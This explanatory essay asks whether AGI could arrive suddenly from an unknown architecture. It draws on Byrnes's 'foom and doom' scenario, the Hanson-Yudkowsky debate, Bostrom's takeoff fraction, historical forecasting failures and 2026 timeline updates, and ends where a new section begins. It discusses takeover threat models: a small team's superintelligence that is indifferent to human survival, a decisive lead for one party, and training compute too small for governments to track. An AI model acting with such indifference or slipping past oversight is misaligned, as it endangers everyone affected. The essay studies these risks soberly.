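# Could AGI arrive suddenly from an unknown architecture?

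## The scenario and the terms used to discuss it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, essentially all the intellectual work people can. Most researchers who forecast its arrival expect it to develop from large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, whose progress they can plot year by year. A minority expect it to come from a design that nobody has found yet. If the minority is right, LLM progress is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, and it could come abruptly, from a group hardly anyone was watching.

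*Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, describes the scenario in detail. In it, researchers are playing with small experimental models of a kind unlike LLMs and publishing the results openly. The work has some niche uses and interests almost nobody. Then one group gets the learning algorithm right. Within two years at most, and conceivably within a single training run, its system goes from seeming irrelevant to outthinking people in essentially every field. It does so on a handful of chips, probably before the developers have released it or used it much. Apart from having more and better LLMs, the rest of the world is much like today's. Byrnes guesses that this is 5 to 25 years off, but adds that nobody knows.

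The "foom" in the title is an old nickname for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities. "Doom" is Byrnes's expectation that such an AI would not care whether people live or die, unless someone first makes a breakthrough in alignment, the work of giving AI the goals its makers intend. He knows that most of the field finds all this outlandish. He estimates that more than 95 percent of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance picture LLMs progressing smoothly to superintelligence.

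### What the words mean

An architecture is the design of a learning system: its parts, how they connect and how they learn. Today's LLMs use the transformer, which dates from 2017. A paradigm also includes the training method and the data. Byrnes expects a new paradigm, though people tend to talk of an unknown architecture. LLMs get most of their ability from imitation learning, or learning to produce what people produced in the same situation. Byrnes expects their successor, which he calls brain-like AGI, to learn mainly by planning, trying things and seeing what works, as he thinks brains do.

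The boundary between LLMs and a new paradigm is not obvious. Developers first train an LLM to predict text, then train it further, for instance to solve problems. Byrnes also counts models that handle images, use tools or run inside supporting software as LLMs, so none of those additions would count as the new paradigm. Continual learning is harder to classify. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he argues that LLMs cannot keep absorbing sound new knowledge into their weights, the stored numbers that hold most of their knowledge. He says that if somebody found a way to make them do this, the result would be more ruthless and alien than the LLMs people are used to. A critic could fairly call that result an LLM with one more improvement. Some of the dispute over whether LLMs will "reach" AGI may therefore be about labels, but the dispute over how suddenly things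 will change is not.

AGI is also hard to define. Byrnes's test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. His interviewer, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, suggested defining it as AI that can take over 80 percent of salaried jobs, but a system might do that and still fail Byrnes's test. Byrnes cares more about whether a system can work out what it doesn't know than about what it already knows. Superintelligence is AI that can work things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

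Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Byrnes thinks AGI of the new kind would need far less training compute, which would make it harder for governments to control AI by tracking large data centres.

Takeoff is the passage from AI of modest importance to superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed that a takeoff counts as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The usual explanation for a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain helps to produce the next. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared this to reinvested interest. A constant investment in a bond earns returns that accumulate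 linearly, y = mt. If the investor reinvests the returns, growth is proportional to what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential y = e^(mt).

Yudkowsky argued that a loop like this in an AI should either fizzle out or explode, since only a finely balanced law of diminishing returns would keep it at a human pace. The equation does not establish this because, as a reader objected under the post, m can take any value. The doubling time is (ln 2)/m, which might be a week or thirty years, so the argument needs either an estimate of m or a reason to think that m increases as the AI improves.

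### Four separate claims

People arguing about sudden AGI often conflate four claims: that the route to AGI is unknown, that nobody can foresee the date, that ability will jump well above its past trend, and that growth will be very fast afterwards. Any one of them can be true while the other three are false.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, considers the case where AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet. He thinks such an idea would most likely take hold when LLMs stop improving, and that progress would then continue at the same rate. Anyone who extended the current trend would get the date of AGI about right without knowing the route, and would see no jump or explosion.

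The date of AGI's arrival can be hard to predict even if it comes from a familiar approach. Forecasts that AGI would arrive soon became popular in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Scepticism followed during 2025, and in early 2026 many experts began to predict that an intelligence explosion was imminent. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts that the models had meanwhile just been getting a bit more useful every month.

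A discontinuity is a jump above trend, defined by its size. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures that size by the years of earlier progress the jump equals, and gives the example of a 2007 jump in computer chess worth a bit over five years. A discontinuity can happen by known means and on schedule. For example, the owner of an existing AI could announce the day on which it will start running on 10,000 times as many chips. Yudkowsky roughly guessed that this might make an algorithm somewhere between brute force and human understanding ten times as fast at finding improvements. If the jump had no further effects, progress would return to its old pace from a higher starting point.

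Growth can become very fast without a jump. AI Impacts points out that in a feedback loop, each step is only a little quicker than the one before, so growth accelerates smoothly. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes this kind of growth. In it, LLMs take over AI research, the research speeds up, and the world changes radically within months. The scenario spells out the steps that lead to this change and places it around 2027.

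Byrnes holds all four claims. Not knowing the design gives him some reason to distrust any forecast of the date, but no reason to expect a jump or an explosion. He needs further premises for those, about how much the new design could do and how little effort it would take to improve. The jump matters especially because AI Impacts judge that one party could arguably gain a decisive lead over everyone else only if there is a large discontinuity somewhere.

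### From Good to Byrnes

Alan Turing thought in 1951 that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", a remark included in the timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. It could therefore design even better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He also wrote that building the first such machine would take a better understanding of the human brain, or of human thought, or both, which is close to Byrnes's view of where the missing idea lies. Good was wrong about the date, having called it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within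 the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*).

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the matter in a long exchange of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange with a live debate from 2011. Yudkowsky held that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights. He thought a small team with a few such insights might build, in a basement, an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He called this "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he said he had stolen.

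Hanson answered with the case of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. If any group could have pulled ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, it was this one. But the team never became radically productive, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need a few key insights plus thousands of small ones, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

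The two also disagreed about how much growth the scenario requires. Hanson put it at over twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings, in roughly a week. Yudkowsky said this did not sound right. He allowed some years for the AI to reach a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth to reach advanced nanotechnology, and he thought his argument worked as well with a rise of two years as with one of a week. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson thought it "quite unlikely" that one team would find an architectural innovation powerful enough to take the team from tiny to ruling the world within weeks, but he told the live audience that the chance was worth protecting against.

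The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the question to a much wider readership with *Superintelligence* (2014), and reduced the speed of takeoff to a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Takeoff is fast if optimization power rises sharply or if recalcitrance is low.

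LLMs then changed the debate by improving steadily as developers gave them more compute and data, without rewriting themselves, which Yudkowsky later said surprised him. Forecasters began extrapolating from these trends. Christiano argued Hanson's side in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*, although Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. LLM forecasters who did expect a fast takeoff based this on the numerator of Bostrom's fraction. They expected AI to get harder to improve, but the effort going into improving it, much of it by AI, to grow even faster.

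Byrnes returns to the basement scenario, but his argument rests on the denominator of the fraction and leaves out self-improvement. He thinks that today's paradigm is the wrong one and that in the right one, improvement would come easily all the way from the first impressive results to superintelligence. Takeoff would then be sharp even if nobody put extra effort into AI research. AI might well speed up the research near the end, but by then the decisive part would be over. *Hard Takeoff* had already listed other causes of a sudden rise, including a last missing "gear" in the machinery of thought and an overhang, which is a stock of some input that a new method could use at once. Yudkowsky had in mind the fast computers that nobody knew how to make think.

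### What a new architecture would have to beat

The LLMs of December 2026 would be hard for a new architecture to surpass. Working as agents, alone or in large teams, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the leading laboratories' code. In 2025 Byrnes cited the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as a problem that had stayed unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. A proof was found with AI in November 2026.

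Byrnes had softened his account of LLMs before that. In the February 2026 interview, he drops his old word "plateau" and says that, if pressed, he would have to admit surprise at how much they can do. He still expects them to fall short in work where people spend months or years building new concepts on other new concepts. One proof, even of a great theorem, does not settle whether he is right, but it makes it harder to attribute the successes of LLMs to similarities between new problems and problems in their training data, which is how he explains their results on Olympiad mathematics.

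Strong LLMs both help and hurt his scenario. He notes that a rival approach will struggle to attract attention or money until it can do something that LLMs can't. The more LLMs can do, the longer a rival stays obscure, and the more abrupt its arrival would look. But stronger LLMs are also more likely to reach AGI first, or to find the new design themselves, and then the small, unnoticed group would have no role.

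### The steps of the argument

To get from an undiscovered design to superintelligence in an unprepared world, the argument needs five things to be true:

1. Nobody can tell much in advance when the breakthrough will come.
2. One missing idea, or a very few, separates today's AI from AGI.
3. Somebody finds it, and does so before LLMs get to AGI by themselves.
4. The new system needs little computing power.
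5. Little further research lies between its first impressive results and superintelligence.

The scenario could fail at more than one step. If AGI takes thousands of insights, as Hanson would expect, progress will be spread over many groups and years. If the new system at first works only on enormous clusters of chips, its makers will be large companies that governments already know about. A commenter on Byrnes's essay predicts that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone will have used a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. The commenter also expects weaker versions of the new paradigm to come first, perhaps in combination with LLMs, which would give the world some warning.

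The steps in this argument are not independent, so it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities, as one could with five independent steps at 70 percent each to get about 17 percent for the whole. Byrnes thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, which the human brain has and LLMs lack. This is why he expects one missing idea, and it is also his main reason for expecting little further research. If he is wrong about the core, both steps lose their main support. His estimate of computing power rests instead on his opinions about what the brain computes and how, so it could be wrong even if the rest of the argument is right.

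## Why the arrival of a breakthrough is hard to foresee

Byrnes's scenario requires a breakthrough that almost nobody foresees. The best-known argument for expecting one is Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He was responding to people who thought it was too early to work on alignment and planned to start once AGI was closer. He argued that they would never get a clear signal that this had happened.

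The title alludes to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky explains that people in a group check whether the others look worried, while trying not to look worried themselves. An alarm bell is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but nobody feels foolish for leaving when it rings, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

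Yudkowsky claims that hardly anyone can foresee when AGI will arrive, and that no sign of its approach will convince everybody. People might ignore the signs even if a few forecasters had the date right.

### Yudkowsky's reasons

People who are about to make a breakthrough often don't know it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939, by Yudkowsky's account, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky grants that some people who say "fifty years" are right, but he argues that not knowing how to do something feels much the same two years before somebody does it as it does fifty years before.

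People who aren't leading a field are in a worse position to predict its breakthroughs than Wright and Fermi were. The date of a breakthrough depends on the people with the most knowledge and the best ideas, but most people who predict it have average knowledge. A researcher's inability to see how to build AGI is therefore weak evidence that researchers at the leading project can't see how either.

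Researchers also judge how hard a problem is by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years pass before one computer science graduate can reproduce in a week a neural network result that once took the whole research community. The most common answer was five years. Work at the frontier always feels hard, because nobody pays experts to do what has become easy, so researchers can't use that feeling to judge how close AGI is.

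Yudkowsky describes a conference panel where well-known AI researchers were agreeing that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes some common sense to resolve. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60 percent on the schemas, and within months a paper reported 70 percent. Yudkowsky concluded that people who can't say what AI will be unable to do in two years are in no position to rule things out for the next ten.

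Yudkowsky also doubted that milestones would show how close AGI was, because the first impressive feats computers manage tend to be ones that people had overrated. Some had thought a machine would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion, but when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people mostly learned that chess didn't require it. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, more seriously because its methods were more general, but he admitted that he couldn't show it meant AGI within ten years. Leading researchers said they would be persuaded that AGI was near if they could see for themselves how to build it with current tools, stopped finding their own work difficult, or met an AI that seemed really clever. Yudkowsky thought these signs would come too late.

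The panel story is weaker evidence than it looks. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room, and Yudkowsky joked that nobody wanted to name a feat that Hassabis would then have DeepMind perform. The panellist who named Winograd schemas was probably right, since language models did not reach about 90 percent accuracy on them until 2019. The inference drawn from the story also challenges only people who claim to know that AGI is decades away, not those who spread their probability over many dates.

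Some warning signs have also come sooner than Yudkowsky imagined. He described a scenario, which he called implausibly specific, in which sceptics still objected in the last couple of years before AGI that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. LLMs have held sensible conversations since about 2022.

### Flight and fission

Wilbur Wright's remark is genuine. He told the story against himself in a speech in Paris in 1908, and said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. He had written to the Smithsonian Institution in 1899 that human flight was possible and only a question of knowledge and skill, so his error was about the date. He made the forecast at the low point of the work, after a summer of gliding in which the wings gave much less lift than the brothers had calculated from the standard tables. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and measured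 the lift themselves, and by the end of 1902 they had a glider they could control.

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he stressed that he was talking about what was possible with the means and knowledge of the time, and Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr were among those who agreed. But a biography of Rutherford quotes him as doubting that anyone would ever manage it.

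Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he was crossing a street when it occurred to him that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent that described critical mass and named uranium and thorium among the unstable elements that might work. He assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He already knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read a novel by H. G. Wells, written in 1913, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's cities in 1956.

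Szilard then pursued beryllium, which looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He wanted to hire someone to test all 92 elements and thought £2,000 would cover it, but he couldn't raise the money. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a short history from the US Department of Energy, attributes the lack of support partly to his being little known among nuclear physicists. After his experiments with indium also failed, he wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent. That month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Germany that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard heard the news in January and sent a telegram to get his patent back.

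The discovery of nuclear fission could easily have come years earlier. Fermi had been bombarding uranium with neutrons, but the thin sheet he put over his samples to block unwanted radiation also stopped the fragments of the split atoms. According to an account published by the Nuclear Museum, Paul Scherrer, in Zurich, saw such fragments coming from thorium and decided that his Geiger counter was broken. Even someone who knew the physics in 1934 could not have forecast when an experimenter would leave off the sheet or trust the Geiger counter.

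Yudkowsky's figure of 90 percent seems to come from a conversation that Szilard described. Early in 1939, Szilard asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to warn Fermi that fission might make bombs possible. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said there was a remote possibility, which he put at 10 percent, that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the figure as 10 percent. The 90 percent is the remaining chance that there would be no chain reaction. The only evidence for it is the recollection, some twenty years later, of Szilard, who had disagreed with Fermi.

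Fermi's doubt was also reasonable, and it was brief. A physicist told Web of Stories that at the end of January 1939 nobody knew whether fission released extra neutrons. On 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn found them in an afternoon. Fermi confirmed the result with his own experiment and was soon working with Szilard on a reactor. Yudkowsky also writes that Fermi predicted in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years off, but he says he has lost the reference, so this report does not rely on that story.

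From then on, insiders could follow the progress. Water turned out to absorb too many neutrons, and Szilard calculated in July that graphite looked better. *First-hand recollections of the first self-sustaining chain reaction* (Hess, 2012) describes how Fermi found a way to damp the reaction enough to prevent a runaway. Fermi ran the reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

Szilard foresaw a nuclear chain reaction five years before the discovery of fission and nine before the reactor, though people usually tell this story to show that even the best experts can't see a breakthrough coming. He was right about the mechanism and its military importance, and he was thinking about secrecy from the start. But he didn't know which element would work or when, and he gave up in the month fission was discovered. An outsider in 1935 also couldn't easily have told that Szilard was the one to listen to.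 The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck in England with "such fantastic ideas".

### What Popper's argument rules out

Szilard knew what property the element must have without knowing which element had it. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that logic sets a limit to foresight of this kind. His argument, in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, was aimed at Marxism and other theories that claim to predict the course of history. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes its five steps, which run roughly as follows:

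1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Historicism, the attempt to make such predictions, therefore fails.

The argument depends on its second step, which Popper defended by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. He also claimed a formal proof, published in 1982, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

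Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* replies that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what nobody knows yet, then nobody has it now, but people might still be able to predict something about what their successors will know. At the start of the twentieth century, for example, some people foresaw television with no idea how to build it.

This objection seems right. Popper's argument rules out fully describing the missing design before anyone has thought of it, but forecasters could still predict that somebody will think of it, roughly when, and what it will be able to do, because none of these is the idea itself. Similarly, a life insurer can't say which of its customers will die next year but can estimate fairly well how many will. Popper himself allowed predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, and a forecast that LLMs will improve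 by a certain amount if developers train them with ten times the compute is of that kind. If AGI depends on an unknown idea, forecasters can still put probabilities on its arrival date, but they have to base them on evidence other than the idea itself.

### A constant chance each year

The simplest way to assign such probabilities is to suppose that in each year without a discovery there is the same chance p of making it. This is like rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, where p is 1/20. Call the expected number of rolls E. The first roll always happens, and with probability 1 − p the player is then back at the start:

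E = 1 + (1 − p)E, so E = 1/p

With this die, E is 20 before the first roll, after fifty failures, and just before the roll that shows a 1. Mathematicians call such a process memoryless. The player's last forecast is off by 19 rolls even though the player has made no mistake. Someone who gives a discovery p = 0.05 each year will likewise say "about twenty years" every year until it happens, including the last. The stories of Fermi and the Wrights would look much the same whether they were good or bad forecasters.

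A breakthrough with an expected wait of twenty years could still arrive early. If the chance of discovery is p = 0.05 every year, the chance that the wait is longer than n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 5, this is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, which leaves a 23 percent chance of a discovery within five years.

A breakthrough is easier to foresee if progress leaves visible partial results. Suppose it needs four pieces, which researchers can only find one after another, with a 1 in 5 chance of finding the next one in any year. The expected wait at the outset is again twenty years, but anyone who can count the pieces as they are found will shorten the forecast to fifteen, ten and then five.

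| | One discovery, p = 1/20 | Four visible pieces, each 1/5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wait at the start | 20 years | 20 years |
| Expected wait just before it arrives | 20 years | 5 years |
| Chance that it arrives within 5 years | 23% | 0.7% |
| Chance that it takes more than 40 years | 13% | 3% |

How hard a breakthrough is to foresee depends on how many ideas are missing and whether anyone can count them. Before December 1938, the chain reaction depended on a single missing discovery. After that, its situation was more like the right-hand column, at least for people inside the project. Yudkowsky thinks AGI will combine the worst features of both situations, because pieces will turn up but nobody will know how many are left, so each success will leave the date about as uncertain as before. In Byrnes's scenario, only one or very few pieces may be missing, though the few people who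 read the researchers' published results might get some warning.

### The record of AGI forecasts

Forecasts of AGI are a more direct test of the argument than aeroplanes and reactors. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked some of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave even odds within 44 years. They asked others, chosen at random, when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the combined forecast gave even odds within 121 years. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date should not be later than the first. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap, because the second group first had to date the automation of four particular jobs, and then of one that they expected to be automated especially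 late. But if a change of wording can move the answer by 77 years, the researchers can't have had a settled view.

Some forecasters did much better. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published the "biological anchors" report, which assumed that AI would improve mainly because developers used more compute. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, credits the report with predicting the current boom. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Four years later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander called it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the period. Alexander may not be a neutral judge, because he helped Kokotajlo with *AI 2027*, and people forget the stories that came out wrong. Still, Cotra and Kokotajlo both foresaw what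 kind of progress was coming, as Szilard had.

Cotra's date has held up less well. She estimated how much training compute AGI would need from several comparisons with biology, including the computing power of the human brain. Then she estimated the growth of effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them. She projected that effective compute would reach the required amount in the 2050s. By early 2026 most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra had given AGI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving by the middle of that range.

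Alexander attributes most of the error to Cotra's estimate that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, when the actual rate was closer to 200 percent. She based her estimate mainly on a study of image recognition, where researchers had already found most of the easy gains, and then adjusted it downwards. She wrote in the report that she had spent the least time on this part. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. The forecast had to cover growth of about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years at the rate she expected and 12 years at the actual rate.

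Others doubt that one bad parameter explains it. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance. The commenter points out that Cotra later brought her date forward by making about five changes to the model, none of which simply increased the rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander replies that she had hardly any studies to choose from. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part was estimating how much compute AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Nobody can settle that until someone builds an AGI and measures how much compute it took.

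Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's report because he expected a new paradigm to make its calculation irrelevant. Alexander found no such shift between 2020 and early 2026. Cotra's forecast date now seems about twenty years too late. If it is, the error arose even though AI developed along the route she had assumed, without an unknown architecture.

Even forecasters who follow AI full time can be wrong about the next few months. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) recounts how researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In the spring, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo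 and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had not changed much and that they felt somewhat more confident.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) abandoned their earlier forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large by November a chance of under 4 percent. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had thought there was a 50 percent chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Now they all think it will probably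 arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

The current state of a single company had surprised them, and the company's own staff presumably knew more about it than they did. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that the date depends on the best knowledge in the field. The surprise involved LLMs, the most closely measured kind of AI, so an obscure project could presumably surprise people more. But METR's estimate is rough. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the November revision may itself be the mistake.

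A larger panel gave much later dates the same year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system able to beat 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier questions, said 2047.

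The panel also made a shorter-term forecast about METR's benchmark, which measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert needs to do it. When the survey opened, the best AI could do tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 percent success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and while it was still running, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was most of the increase that the median expert had expected over eight months.

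In November, Lifland and his co-authors gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The panel's experts gave AGI only a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it comes this century. The two forecasts use different milestones, and the panel answered before METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed, so some of the gap might close if the panel answered again. But Yudkowsky's claim that no sign will convince everybody looks sound so far, since well-informed people have watched the same models improve and still disagree by decades.

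### Selected stories and late arrivals

Yudkowsky's stories were selected by hindsight. People remember Wright and Fermi because the outcome made their doubts look foolish, while nobody repeats the remarks of engineers who correctly said something was fifty years away. The atomic bomb is also unusual, as one of the few technologies that took a measured ability far above its earlier trend. Forecasts can be too early as well, as with fusion power, which physicists have been expecting for decades. AI forecasters have erred in both directions, and Good was too early when he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000. To find out how often experts miss an approaching breakthrough, someone would have to choose technologies without knowing how they turned out, then compare the forecasts with the actual dates. The anecdotes show only that the people closest to a breakthrough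 sometimes put it decades too late. This is enough to rule out certainty that AGI is far off, but it doesn't make an early arrival likely.

A breakthrough whose route is unknown could also take a very long time. A player with the 20-sided die has a 13 percent chance of needing more than forty rolls. The real situation is worse because nobody knows p, and every year of failure is evidence that it is low. If a forecaster thinks p is equally likely to be 1/5 or 1/50, the expected wait is 27.5 years. After twenty years without success, the higher value has become very unlikely, and the forecaster should expect to wait about 49 more years. More money and researchers would shorten the expected wait by raising p.

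Alexander warns against drawing comfort from this. Critics of Cotra's report argued that since her model might be wrong, people could go on assuming that nothing unusual would happen soon. The model apparently was wrong, but in the other direction. Rabi had made a similar objection when Fermi called a 10 percent chance of a chain reaction a remote possibility. Rabi said that 10 percent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought the cautious course was to assume that the chain reaction would work and prepare for it, while Fermi thought it more cautious to play the possibility down. Rabi's reply is a good reason to take a 10 percent chance of sudden AGI seriously. But Fermi had a specific experiment in mind when he gave his number, and nobody has such an experiment for an architecture that doesn't exist yet. Any estimate for sudden AGI has to rest on other evidence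 about how much is missing and how many people are looking for it.

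## Whether one missing idea separates today's AI from AGI

Byrnes thinks that LLMs lack only the "simple(ish) core" of intelligence, and that AI companies are making up for its absence with enormous amounts of compute and engineering. *Foom & Doom 1* uses robots to explain what such a core could do. A person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot with only a few hours of practice. Economists tend to think people will have to develop good robotics software, while LLM-focused researchers expect AIs to develop it. Byrnes expects AGI itself to be good robotics software, because it would learn to control a new body the way it learns everything else.

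Byrnes is right only if a simple and very general learning algorithm exists and LLMs lack it. Most of his evidence comes from biology, which can support the algorithm's existence but can't show what LLMs lack.

### The cortex and the genome

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has some 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks they all start with random connections and run more or less the same learning algorithm, whether they end up handling sight, speech or plans. This fits experiments in which Mriganka Sur's group at MIT rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could later use that part to see, if crudely. But cortical areas also differ. The motor cortex, for instance, largely lacks one of the six layers. The cortex also depends on other parts of the brain, as Byrnes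 acknowledges, so it may be only one of several things a designer would have to understand.

Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. Byrnes points out that a correct and complete theory would let someone write a program that could see, talk and found companies, whereas the existing simulations are toy models. He concludes that at least one powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered. This seems safe, but AGI might be built before anyone discovers that algorithm, just as LLMs learned to write essays before anyone knew how the cortex does it.

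Byrnes also argues that the brain's algorithm must be simple enough to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. Recording one bit about each would take 12,500 gigabytes, over 16,000 times the 750 megabytes the genome can hold. So the genome can't contain a wiring diagram, let alone everything an adult knows. It has to contain rules for growing a brain and for learning. Those rules probably take up far less than 750 megabytes, since most human DNA has no known function and much of the rest is for building other parts of the body, such as the liver and skin.

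Still, the genome's 750 megabytes could hold about 19 million lines of computer code at 40 characters a line, or ten thousand separate mental tools of 75 kilobytes each. We therefore can't tell from its size whether the brain has one simple core or a large collection of specialised parts. The size also doesn't limit how long people might take to discover the rules, or how much computing power they need to run them. The genome also works only inside a living cell, whose machinery a programmer would have to replace.

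LLMs also easily meet the genome argument's standard of simplicity. The genome corresponds to the program that trains an LLM, not to the hundreds of gigabytes of weights it produces, and the essentials of that program fit in a few thousand lines of code. A critic who commented on Byrnes's essay thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, and that the brain is far more complex. The genome argument makes it plausible that AGI could have a simple design, but it gives no reason to think that design would differ from an LLM's.

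### Chimpanzees and culture

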